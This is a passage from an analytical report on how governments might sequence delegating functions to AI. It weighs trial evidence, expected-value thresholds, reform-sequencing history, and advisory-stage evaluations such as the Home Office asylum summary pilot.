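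The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the experiment, found no evidence that Copilot raised productivity. Its *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*, published in August 2025, covers a pilot with 1,000 licences, about 70% for volunteers and 30% for staff picked at random. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that most users saved a little time, mainly on written tasks. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer than before, partly because staff took on tasks they would not have attempted without the tool. Users made slides over seven minutes faster on average, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, but the slides were worse and needed correcting.

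The evaluation could have missed a modest gain in productivity. Only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, and the evaluation did not estimate what the same staff would have done without the tool.

Australian results support the same conclusion. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, the staff who gained most saved around an hour a day on summarising, first drafts and searching for information. About 65% of managers saw their teams become more productive, but only about 40% of participants could shift time to more valuable work. Quality improved less than speed, and staff had to spend time checking the output.

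These trials tested an office assistant, and the British ones ran mostly in late 2024. Today's agents can do much more of a task on their own, so the savings may now be larger. Managers still determine whether the saved time becomes output. Half an hour saved in pieces across emails and meetings is hard to use for anything else, but an office with a queue can use it to work on the next claim. The value rule therefore favours functions with a backlog and a countable result, such as claims decided, and these are often functions where a mistake binds a particular person.

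The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 staff at a department that has such queues. The trial aimed to assess task efficiency, job satisfaction and work quality. Those aims are reasonable for an office assistant, but a minister deciding whether to delegate benefit claims would also need to know how many more claims the department settled and how many of them it decided correctly.

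Claimed savings can also leave out the time spent on supervision. One World Economic Forum case study covers a pilot at the German Federal Employment Agency, where an agent turns requests for software changes into structured tickets for developers. The estimated saving is around 150 hours a month, based on 20 tickets a day at 20 minutes each. That is all the time the task used to take, so the estimate doesn't account for the human oversight described in the same case study.

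### The case for moving quickly

Advocates of speed can accept these points and still argue that minutes saved today are the wrong measure, because the main value of AI in government lies in what governments will need to do later. Vaintrob (2025) makes this case for the United States in *The AI Adoption Gap*. She cites evidence that private employers are four times as likely as public ones to mention AI in job listings, and that the Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving civilian agencies further behind.

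She expects the gap to widen even if the government's delay stays the same. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every year, and a government always runs two years behind. When the best systems are at 4, the government is at 1, a gap of 3. Two years later they are at 16 and the government is at 4, a gap of 12.

Vaintrob gives three reasons for governments to adopt AI quickly. Officials without good AI may be unable to understand and respond to dangers that AI creates. Companies that use AI well may outgrow democratic oversight, particularly if they also supply the government's systems. And an agency that holds back may later adopt AI in a rush after a public failure or a change of political priorities, with no time for testing and no experts of its own.

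The last reason, which counters the argument for waiting, is that a ministry that waits may learn nothing and then delegate everything anyway under pressure. In the earlier example, waiting a year to learn whether the AI works was worth 6.3 and a small trial 5.8, but a rushed delegation was worth only 0.9. If the chance of such a rush is greater than about one in ten, the small trial is the better choice. Waiting still beats an irreversible delegation unless the rush is almost certain. The danger of rushing later is therefore a good reason to start trials early, but not to hand over whole functions.

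Vaintrob does not want government to adopt AI everywhere at once. The dangers she lists include suppliers or insiders shaping government systems to their own ends, failures where reliability matters more than efficiency, and other countries speeding up in response. She thinks a general push for speed could remove important safeguards for negligible gains, and prefers measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and improving the government's data.

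Vaintrob's priorities also differ from the Forum's, although both start from value. She would begin with agencies that deal with economic policy, diplomacy and the security of AI. Both put monitoring for cyberattacks near the top. But she also wants AI to help with national security decisions and international negotiations, while the Forum places most security functions and most policy planning in its bottom tier. The Forum scores the work governments do now, while Vaintrob is concerned with work they may have to do in a crisis. A government has to decide which of these it means before it can use "where AI adds most value" to set an order of delegation.

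In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) want faster and deeper change. They compare the arrival of AI agents to the invention of modern bureaucracy in the nineteenth century, and warn governments against spending heavily just to catch up with today's technology. They also write that nobody has a playbook yet, that many AI transformation efforts are bound to fail as currently run, and that their paper does not examine AI safety and ethics in depth. These caveats matter because they envision agents composing services for each person on the spot, and such a system would be hard to test in advance.

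Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave a more practical reason to move quickly in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. He said the average age of doctors, teachers and back-office staff is over 50 in much of the rich world, so the question is whether automation can keep up with retirement. The German employment agency estimates that 35% of its workforce will retire or leave by 2032. If no one will be there to do the work, AI should be compared with leaving it undone. This strengthens the case for delegation, but it also means there will be no staff to take the work back.

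The case for speed and the Forum's ranking do not come from independent groups. Kilian contributed to both *The Agentic State* and the Forum's framework, whose authors thank Ilves for his advice.

### Claims and complaints written with AI

Citizens are adopting AI too, and some of their use creates more work for governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which a public service faced more requests, or longer and more complex ones, and a credible source blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. In 87% of cases, people used chatbots to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process by hand. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

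British offices describe the same pattern. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which retells reporting by the *Guardian*, complaints to local authorities used to run to about two pages, and most are now around ten times as long. New claims by individuals at employment tribunals rose 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June, while the tribunals concluded fewer cases and had 70,000 open at the end of June. The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase over three years* also reports that a tenant who used AI to claim $40,000 for problems such as a broken dryer was awarded $80.

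It is uncertain how much of the growth AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and note that some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Transport for London received 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous record. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* points out that benefit appeals in Britain have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for claimants appeared in 2022. But appeals also rise when a ministry refuses more claims or makes worse decisions.

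The mechanism is still plausible. Many services can cope only because applying is tiresome and eligible people give up. Tom Loosemore, a consultant who wrote the *Computer Weekly* article, asked an AI agent whether his council tax was too high. The agent found that his home was in a higher band than all his neighbours'. He estimates that having it prepare and submit an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12 pence.

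This makes the value of delegation harder to estimate, because the number of cases will not stay fixed. Suppose an office handles 10,000 complaints a year at two hours each, and AI cuts the time by 40%. If the number of complaints stays the same, the office saves 8,000 hours. If complaints rise by a third, the saving falls to 4,000 hours, and if they rise by two-thirds, it disappears. A better service can attract more cases. Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that a Boston app for requesting city services led to a 33% increase in reports. Researchers at the think tank New America therefore call AI a "demand machine" (Route Fifty, *AI risks creating a 'demand machine' for governments, report warns*, 2026).

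Some of the new demand is itself a benefit. A person who finally claims money she is legally entitled to is better off, but the ministry records only a cost, so a government that measures value by its own savings would count her claim as a failure.

Growing demand also weakens the cautious rule, because errors are harder to reverse when appeals are slow. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, up 10% from the year before, and that an average investigation takes 53 weeks. The ombudsman's casework director linked the surge partly to AI tools, which also give people wrong information about the office's powers.

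Advocates of speed see the flood as a reason for governments to deploy their own agents. Ilves warns against keeping citizens' agents out with more puzzles and in-person appointments, since many of these citizens have legitimate needs. Schmitz and colleagues agree that such obstacles mostly deter poor and vulnerable people. But they do not find that the flood poses a severe operational risk so far, and they expect measures such as fees and request limits to contain most cases. They think the danger is that governments will resort to these measures because nothing else works quickly enough. Redesigning a service can take years, so they recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed. They expect these to be services that offer money and have complicated applications, such as courts and tax refunds.

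Governments that have responded with AI have delegated very little to it. They introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, and nearly all of these tools handle one step, such as sorting public comments or spotting forged medical certificates. This limited use suits the problem, since 90% of the cases involved longer or more complicated submissions, and offices receiving them first need help with reading. AI can provide that help while officials still make every decision, but a complainant would still lose her case if a summary left out the one valid point in her 200-page complaint.

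Other remedies need no AI. Some British authorities are considering word limits and forms with fixed fields instead of an open text box, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) gives examples of rationing that do not make people work harder to apply. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles British complaints about refused requests for information, prioritises cases with the greatest public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, draws lots among applications above a certain score. mySociety, which runs a website where people publish their requests for information, prefers to make answers available to everyone, so that other people don't need to ask and offices have fewer requests to process.

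## Ranking the same functions when the two rules conflict

The cautious rule and the value rule can rank the same functions very differently. Suppose a ministry is thinking of delegating three functions: booking appointments at its offices, deciding who is eligible for a benefit, and writing safety rules for factories. The figures in this example are invented but plausible in size.

### One scale for three functions

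The ministry needs eight estimates for each function. N is the number of cases a year, and c is the staff cost that AI saves on each case. L is the average cost of a wrong decision, mostly to the people affected. Officials get a share h of cases wrong, a good AI would get a share a wrong, and a bad AI a share b. T is the number of years before anybody notices that the AI is bad, and u is the share of the harm that cannot be remedied.

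A good AI is then worth this much a year:

V = N × [c + (h − a) × L]

A bad AI causes this much unrecoverable loss before the ministry stops it:

D = N × T × (b − h) × L × u

For appointments, AI saves £2 on each of 2 million bookings. It also halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, which saves another 20p a booking because each error costs somebody about £20. The total saving is £4.4 million a year. A bad AI would get 6% of bookings wrong, four points more than officials do. Complaints would expose it in about five weeks, after some 8,000 extra errors costing £160,000. The ministry could put right all but 5% of that, leaving a lasting loss of £8,000.

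| | Booking appointments | Benefit eligibility | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year (N) | 2 million | 1 million | 50 |
| Saving per case (c) | £2 | £30 | £200,000 |
| Cost of an error (L) | £20 | £2,000 | £50 million |
| Error rate of officials (h) | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Error rate of a good AI (a) | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Error rate of a bad AI (b) | 6% | 15% | 10% |
| Years until detection (T) | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
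| Share never recovered (u) | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| Yearly value of a good AI (V) | £4.4 million | £90 million | £35 million |
| Unrecoverable loss from a bad AI (D) | £8,000 | £56 million | £360 million |
| Highest acceptable chance that the AI is bad | 99.8% | 62% | 9% |

Ranking by value puts benefits first, then rules, then booking. Ranking by loss, with the smallest first, gives booking, benefits, rules. Both put benefits ahead of rules, so they disagree only about where booking belongs.

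The last row of the table combines the two. If p is the chance that the AI turns out bad, a trial gains V with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. Its expected value is positive when (1 − p) × V is greater than p × D, or equivalently when p is below V / (V + D). The ministry could try AI on bookings even if it were almost sure the AI would turn out bad, but should try it on safety rules only if it is at least 91% confident the AI will turn out good.

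But a high threshold does not mean a large gain. The next table shows the average gain per trial, in millions of pounds, for different values of p.

| Chance that the AI is bad | Booking appointments | Benefit eligibility | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 82.7 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 75.4 | −4.5 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 46.2 | −83.5 |
| 65% | 1.5 | −4.9 | −221.8 |

When p is 5%, the value rule gives the best order. At 65%, only booking is worth trying. At 10% or 30%, the best order is benefits, then booking, with the rules left to officials, and neither ranking rule produces that order. Benefits stay in first place until p reaches about 60%, so a ministry that started with bookings because they are harmless would often give up most of the available gain. If it has enough staff to supervise both, it can start both at once.

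A trial that is beneficial on average may still be worth postponing if waiting would reveal whether the AI works. The threshold doesn't account for this because it compares a trial only with never delegating.

### What moves the thresholds

The number of cases appears in both V and D, so it cancels out. A trial on a tenth of all claims has the same threshold as one on all of them, though it puts only a tenth as much at risk. This is why safety rules do so badly here even though there are only 50 a year.

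The time until detection matters far more. If engineers could spot bad safety rules in half a year instead of three, the loss would fall from £360 million to £60 million and the threshold would rise from 9% to 37%. A benefits fault that went uncorrected for four years, roughly as long as Robodebt lasted, would lower the threshold for benefits from 62% to 29%.

Much of the value also depends on the AI making fewer mistakes than officials. If it made just as many, the threshold would be 35% for benefits and 3% for safety rules. The assumed advantage on safety rules is one percentage point, or one fewer faulty rule every two years, which no ministry could measure with confidence.

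One fair criticism is that the calculation for safety rules compares one year of gains with three years of losses. Counting three years of gains raises the threshold to 23%, still by far the lowest of the three. The formulas also omit the staff time that a bad AI saves while it runs and the cost of repairing whatever harm can be repaired. These two omissions have opposite effects on the thresholds.

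### Rights, shared errors and an unknown p

Suppose the AI got 9% of benefit decisions wrong, compared with 8% for officials. The formula would still give a positive value of £10 million a year, because the £30 million saved on staff outweighs the £20 million cost of extra errors. Yet 10,000 more people would get a wrong decision each year so that the ministry could save money. If the law gives each of them a right to a correct decision, the saving does not make up for the wrong done to them. A ministry can set a limit outside the formula, for instance that no delegation may raise the error rate for any group of claimants.

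The sums also treat one large failure like many small ones. Suppose 100 offices share the million benefit claims equally. If each buys its own system, and each system has a 30% chance of being bad, about 30 offices will get a bad one and lose £16.8 million between them. If all 100 buy the same system, the average loss is still £16.8 million, but there is a 30% chance of losing £56 million at once. A loss that size would mean 70,000 wrong decisions in one year on top of the 80,000 officials already make. Appeals would take longer, some claimants would give up, and both T and u would rise, so the real loss would be greater than £56 million.

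Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm throughout a field algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because its users all make the same mistakes. Raghavan has since defended monoculture against many of its critics, with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They consider employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may well get the job at the next, and since the number of jobs is fixed, just as many people end up without one as when every firm ranks differently. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm.

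The argument about jobs does not carry over well to benefits. The law sets conditions for a benefit but usually doesn't limit the number of awards, so a wrong refusal doesn't free a place for anyone else. A person whom one model misjudges for unemployment, housing and disability support could lose all three. The point about detection carries over better, since a ministry that finds a fault in one system can correct it everywhere. But it has to find the fault first, and with a single system it can't compare results from offices that decide differently.

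Using a second AI to check the first may help less than it seems to. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this problem in software security, where related models now write, review and attack code. The chance that a flaw gets past both the writer and the reviewer is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which grows when both find the same cases hard. Suppose one benefit claim in ten is hard, and the deciding and auditing systems each fail on a random half of the hard claims and on none of the others. Each system then fails on 5% of all claims, and both fail on one claim in 40, compared with one in 400 if their failures were independent.

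Two departments with separate budgets and managers can still share blind spots in this way if they license the same model. Ghanem says that nobody has yet measured the effect across all three security roles. Evidence from human work suggests it is real, though. He cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

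Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy a system should have: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attack. The formulas cover consequence through L, reversibility through u and, roughly, verifiability through T. They leave out time-criticality and exposure to attack, such as claimants and firms learning to fool the system.

The ministry still doesn't know p. It can start from a guess and revise it as evidence arrives, but evidence arrives much faster for some functions than for others. If experienced officials decide 1,000 benefit claims again, they will find that a good AI got about 50 wrong and a bad one about 150, so the ministry can easily tell which it has. For safety rules, if the ministry starts with p at 30% and the AI writes five faultless rules, p falls only to 23%. It would take 20 faultless rules in a row to bring p below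 the 9% threshold, and even a good AI would manage that only 54% of the time. Since faults take three years to appear, the supplier will probably have replaced the model before the ministry knows how well it performed.

### Functions that enable others

A one-off ranking is based on each function's separate value, but delegating some functions makes others easier. The World Economic Forum says data quality, data exchange between agencies and identity verification are such functions, and advises governments to give them priority even where their own value looks moderate. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to start with the functions that score highest. Identity verification ranks 33rd of 70 on its list and data exchange 37th, which puts data exchange among the functions that the Forum says governments should only monitor and prepare.

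Suppose that having AI clean up income records is worth only £1 million a year on its own, which would put it below booking in a ranking by value. Suppose also that better records reduce the error rate on benefits from 5% to 4% for a good AI and from 15% to 12% for a bad one. The yearly value of delegating benefits then rises from £90 million to £110 million, the possible loss falls from £56 million to £32 million, and the threshold rises from 62% to 77%. Cleaning the records is therefore worth £21 million a year if the government later delegates benefits, and £1 million if it never does.

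That still doesn't settle which should come first. If p is 30% and the ministry would stop a bad system after its first year, a ministry that delays delegating benefits for a year to clean the records would need nearly five years to catch up with one that started on benefits at once. Cleaning the records first makes sense if the delegation will last a decade, but a ministry that expects to replace its systems every three years might do better to clean them while the benefits trial is running.

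### Lessons that do not transfer

Practice in supervising the booking system may shorten the detection time, T, for the next function, and halving T for benefits would raise the threshold for benefits from 62% to 76%. But a good record on bookings, like one on parking permits, leaves p for benefits almost unchanged.

There is also a theoretical reason to decide function by function. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) finds that it is rational for a person to let an AI make whatever decision arises only under severe conditions. If the AI shares her values, she must be ready to adopt its expectations on everything, so that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, they must still be almost perfectly aligned. Delegating one kind of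 decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment, just as people use financial advisers who know more than they do, even though they would rather not pay the fees.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent has options its principal lacked, and so meets different problems. A system that reads bank records, for example, has to decide thousands of times a week whether a regular transfer from an uncle counts as income, a question that never comes up for a caseworker who sees only payslips. A trial that measures error rates on the old cases therefore does not show how well the system will do on the new ones. The theory assumes ideally rational agents on both sides, which they concede is seldom true of neural networks, so they offer their conditions as a benchmark and not as a test that an office could apply.

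### How the first transfer affects the next

Economists studied the order of reforms when Eastern Europe left central planning. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government choosing the speed and order of reforms with uncertain outcomes. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that the best order creates constituencies for later reforms. Roland (2003), in *Transition*, explains why popular reforms should come first. If reforms depend on one another, a country partway through them can only go on or go back, and voters who like the early results will accept unpopular later steps to keep them.

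Suppose instant benefit decisions are worth 3 to most claimants, and letting the ministry's software read their bank accounts means a loss of privacy they value at 1. They would refuse if the ministry asked only for the access. Once they are used to instant decisions, and the ministry explains that these cannot continue without the access, they choose between 3 − 1 = 2 and nothing, and accept.

The same mechanism should worry a government that delegates to AI. Roland wants to build momentum because he thinks the destination, a working market economy, is desirable. With AI the destination is in doubt, so a ministry should want to be able to stop. Success with bookings would create satisfied users, a supplier with a contract and a minister with an achievement to defend, who might all favour moving on to benefits and then to rules. Neither that success nor their support would be evidence that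 AI writes good safety rules. In an earlier version of their paper, Dewatripont and Roland note that gradual reform may become harder to reverse because investment responds strongly to it, which was an advantage in Eastern Europe but would be a drawback here.

Roland also describes the opposing view, that partial reform creates groups who profit from it and block further reform. In government, a supplier paid for an AI whose output officials must check and correct by hand may have little interest in providing a better one.

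Political scientists have found that order matters when national governments pass power to lower ones. Falleti's *A Sequential Theory of Decentralization and Its Effects on the Intergovernmental Balance* (2004) compares Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, looking closely at Colombia, where the power of mayors and governors grew most, and Argentina, where it grew least. Presidents prefer to transfer tasks first, then money, and political authority last, while mayors and governors prefer the reverse.

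Colombia decentralized political authority first. In 1986 it let citizens elect their mayors, whom governors had appointed for a century. The new mayors formed a federation, lobbied the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution, and won a rising share of national revenue. When the government transferred responsibility for schools in 1993, it transferred the money too.

Argentina delegated tasks first. In 1978 its military government gave the provinces about 6,500 schools with 900,000 pupils, but no funds to run them. Running them cost the equivalent of a fifth of what the provinces received from the national government. Governors had to ask for special grants to keep schools open, and when democracy returned in 1983 they focused on getting money rather than political authority. The president used the grants to buy their support. In 1991 the national government was able to transfer the secondary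 schools to the provinces, again without funding.

A ministry that delegates to AI faces a similar choice about the office that supervises the system. If the office becomes responsible for the AI's errors before it has the staff to find them, then like the Argentine governors, it will have to ask for money every year from people whose savings depend on refusing. If it first receives a budget for checking and the power to switch the system off, it can refuse the next delegation or demand conditions.

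The comparison has limits. Argentina's generals could have imposed almost any order, so the sequence may partly reflect who was strong at the start, and Falleti holds that whoever prevails at the start usually chooses the first reform. The first step was also not quite final, because the governors won a better deal on revenue in 1988, after the president's party lost ground in an election. But that took them ten years, and the second transfer of schools soon cancelled the gain.

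*HAIF* describes a similar drift inside organisations, which under pressure to be productive "ratchet delegation upward". It offers this as a premise, without evidence, but its remedies take little effort: a register of what the team has delegated and why, and a practice of moving tasks back to people without treating it as a failure. The ministry in the example could go further and write down the conditions for letting AI write safety rules, such as a detection time of under six months, before it delegates any bookings. Those conditions will be easier to agree on before any supplier, minister or department depends on the answer.

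## Advisory roles as the first stage

Writing down the conditions for the next delegation helps only if the ministry can later check whether the AI meets them. Under most proposals for AI in government, the evidence for that check would come from an advisory stage, in which the AI recommends and an official decides.

Starting AI in advisory roles suits almost everyone involved. The law usually names an official who must decide, and an AI that only advises leaves that official in place, answerable to the same courts and managers as before. The official can also stop a mistake before it affects anyone. Caputo suggests this division of work even for setting the risk level at which an AI company must test its systems thoroughly. An AI could do the research and propose a figure, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

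Advisory roles are also easier to defend in public. In July 2026 the British government accepted proposals to let AI identify, sort and summarise police evidence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* presents the software as better equipment for officers, who keep their professional judgement. According to the announcement, the average fraud case has over 4 million documents. At a minute each, one officer working full time would need about 40 years to read them, so in practice the software will determine which documents people read.

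### Four forms of advice

Advisory jobs influence the result in very different ways. Rystrøm and colleagues object that existing classifications label both a single risk score and several paragraphs of text as "suggesting". The table separates four forms of advice.

| Form of advice | What the official still does | What the AI has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising material | Weighs the facts and decides | Which facts she sees, in what order and in what words |
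| Flagging or sorting cases | Examines the cases and decides them | Which cases get attention, how soon and under what suspicion |
| Recommending an outcome | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | The answer she starts from |
| Drafting the decision | Edits and signs | The outcome, the reasons and the arguments the text addresses |

Drafting belongs in the grid's second column, decisions signed by a human, but offices often describe it as assistance too.

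A recommendation can be easier to resist than a summary, even though the AI seems to gain influence from the top of the table to the bottom. An official who doubts a recommendation to refuse asylum can open the file and look for reasons to grant it, but if a summary leaves out an applicant's arrest, she has no reason to look for it. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a tool that summarises interview transcripts. Johari (2026) writes that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account without showing where the new version departs from the original. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, 2026) argues that a human signature on the final decision doesn't solve this problem, because the tool has already shaped what the official knows.

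Flagging leaves each decision to an official but can put innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest claims. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so an official who assumes that a flagged claim is fraudulent will be wrong about 85% of the time. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) describes a fraud detection system that led California to invalidate 1.1 million benefit claims during the pandemic, more than half of them legitimate.

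Mistakes in the other direction are harder to see, because nobody complains about a fraud that the system missed. Missed cases are also hard to see when AI sorts them. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reports plans for a tool that helps judges identify cases ready for trial. A judge would still hear every case, but one that the tool overlooked could wait longer in a queue of about 80,000.

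An official who receives only a recommendation must still find the reasons for it, and may discover that there are none. A draft supplies the reasons too. British immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates, but not to analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the list of disputed issues largely determines which questions the judgment answers.

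The judges may also use the tool after reaching a decision, asking it to compare the decision with summaries of the evidence and point out omissions. The AI then can't influence the judge's first view of the case, but it can still catch something she forgot. An office could likewise show officials a recommendation only after they have recorded a provisional decision.

### Shadow runs and visible advice

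An advisory stage can teach an office how often the AI is wrong, which cases it gets wrong, and how officials use its advice. The office has to show officials the advice to learn how they use it. But it can measure the AI's accuracy better by starting with a shadow run, in which it records the AI's answers and officials decide without seeing them.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of benefit claims and officials alone in 85%. If officials see the AI's advice and always accept it, they agree with it 100% of the time, but they would also do so if the AI were right in only 60% of cases. The agreement rate therefore can't be used to judge accuracy unless somebody checks the outcomes independently.

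In a shadow run of 1,000 claims, each with a yes or no answer, the results would look like this if the AI and the officials made their mistakes independently:

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 765 | 135 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 15 |

The AI and the officials agree on 780 claims and disagree on 220. If a panel of experienced officials decides those 220 again, it finds the AI right on 135 and the officials right on 85. That difference of 50 in 1,000 claims is the five-point gap in accuracy, so the office learns which is more accurate by rechecking fewer than a quarter of the claims. It doesn't learn how often both are wrong, because the 15 shared mistakes are among the 780 claims on which they agree. A random sample of 200 of those 780 would contain about four shared mistakes, or more if the same claims are hard for both.

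The shadow run, in which officials don't see the AI's answers, has to come first. Once they see those answers, the office no longer has a record of what they would have decided alone, unless it has them decide some cases without the AI's answers. During a shadow run, the office doesn't get the time savings that advice might bring, and it can't learn how staff behave when an answer is on the screen. A shadow run also works less well for summaries, which give no answer to compare with the official's. To test a summary, an office would have to give the same case to two officials, one with the summary and one with only the transcript, and compare their decisions.

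An AI's success as an adviser doesn't show how well it would do alone. If the AI is right in 90% of claims, and officials correct half of its mistakes and accept everything else, the two together are right in 95%. Removing the officials would then double the number of wrong decisions. An office that saw only the joint result would overestimate the AI's accuracy.

The work may also change once an official is no longer involved. Summarising interviews well does not show that a system can judge whether a witness is telling the truth. Applicants who know that no person will read their claim have more reason to learn which phrases improve their chances. Officials may also have been handling information the AI never received, such as a late letter or a phone call from a claimant's daughter.

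### Whether people with AI advice do better than either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a measure of how widely individual results spread. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

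The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination gained 0.46 over people alone where people were better, and lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

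When a benefit claim has only two possible answers, overruling the AI raises accuracy only if officials are right more than half the times they do it. If they overrule it on 100 of the 1,000 claims and are right on 60, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If they are right on 40, it falls to 88%. In the shadow run, officials were right on only 85 of the 220 disagreements, or 39%, so always insisting on their own view would bring accuracy back down to 85%.

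Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and reached nearly the same result from 420 mostly different papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

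People and AI together did better where they handled different parts of the task. This would suit a benefits office in which officials establish who lives with whom and software calculates the award. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as an idea to test in new experiments, since the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the paper gives no separate figure for officials. People recruited on paid online task sites gained less from AI than other participants, so caseworkers might gain more than the average suggests.

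### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that caseworkers used on real claims. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's policy notes on applicants' home countries. The Home Office tried the summaries in two offices during two eight-week periods in 2024, with 60 and then 45 staff using them and 15 working without them each time. Staff logged their own times for 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without.

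Caseworkers who had summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a 32% saving that implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time, so the office saved no time overall if checking a summary against its transcript took a specialist more than 23 minutes. In a separate trial, the search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

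Of the 26 users who answered the survey, 23% (probably six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. Some said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, but this removed the easiest way for caseworkers to check a doubtful sentence.

The Home Office concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Its quality checkers had passed a similar share of sampled decisions in both groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a harmful effect. In the department's routine checks, 6% of decisions are unsatisfactory and probably wrong (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%, the Home Office would have needed about 1,200 cases in each group. The evaluation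 also depended on 11 interviews to find out whether staff relied too much on the summaries, and people are poor judges of that in themselves.

This was a comparison of two groups, not a shadow run, so nobody knows what the caseworkers with summaries would have decided without them. The baseline quality of decisions is also uncertain. Tuckett, the independent inspector of the borders and immigration system, calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard. The Home Office's figure for the same year was 62%, and his inspectors could not reconcile the two. With an eight-point gap between the baseline figures, a change of a few points caused by AI would be hard to detect.

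The safeguards weakened after the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' letters and replies to information requests, says the summaries were rolled out to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. The rollout presumably began at the end of the month, because a minister told Parliament on 20 April that it had not yet happened (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Between April and July, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries and found a higher error rate than in the pilot, according to Open Rights Group, which wants the tools suspended. Even at the pilot's 9% error rate, specialists checking 0.3% of 10,000 summaries would find about three of the 900 flawed ones. The other 897 would reach caseworkers, whereas in the pilot specialists removed every flawed summary they found.

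The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that nobody can use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Both tools run on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the department would have to run new tests to find out.

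Tuckett also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters. In his survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. An office that approves AI only for summarising may therefore already have staff using it to draft decisions, and its evaluation of the approved tool won't cover that use.

### Skipping the advisory stage

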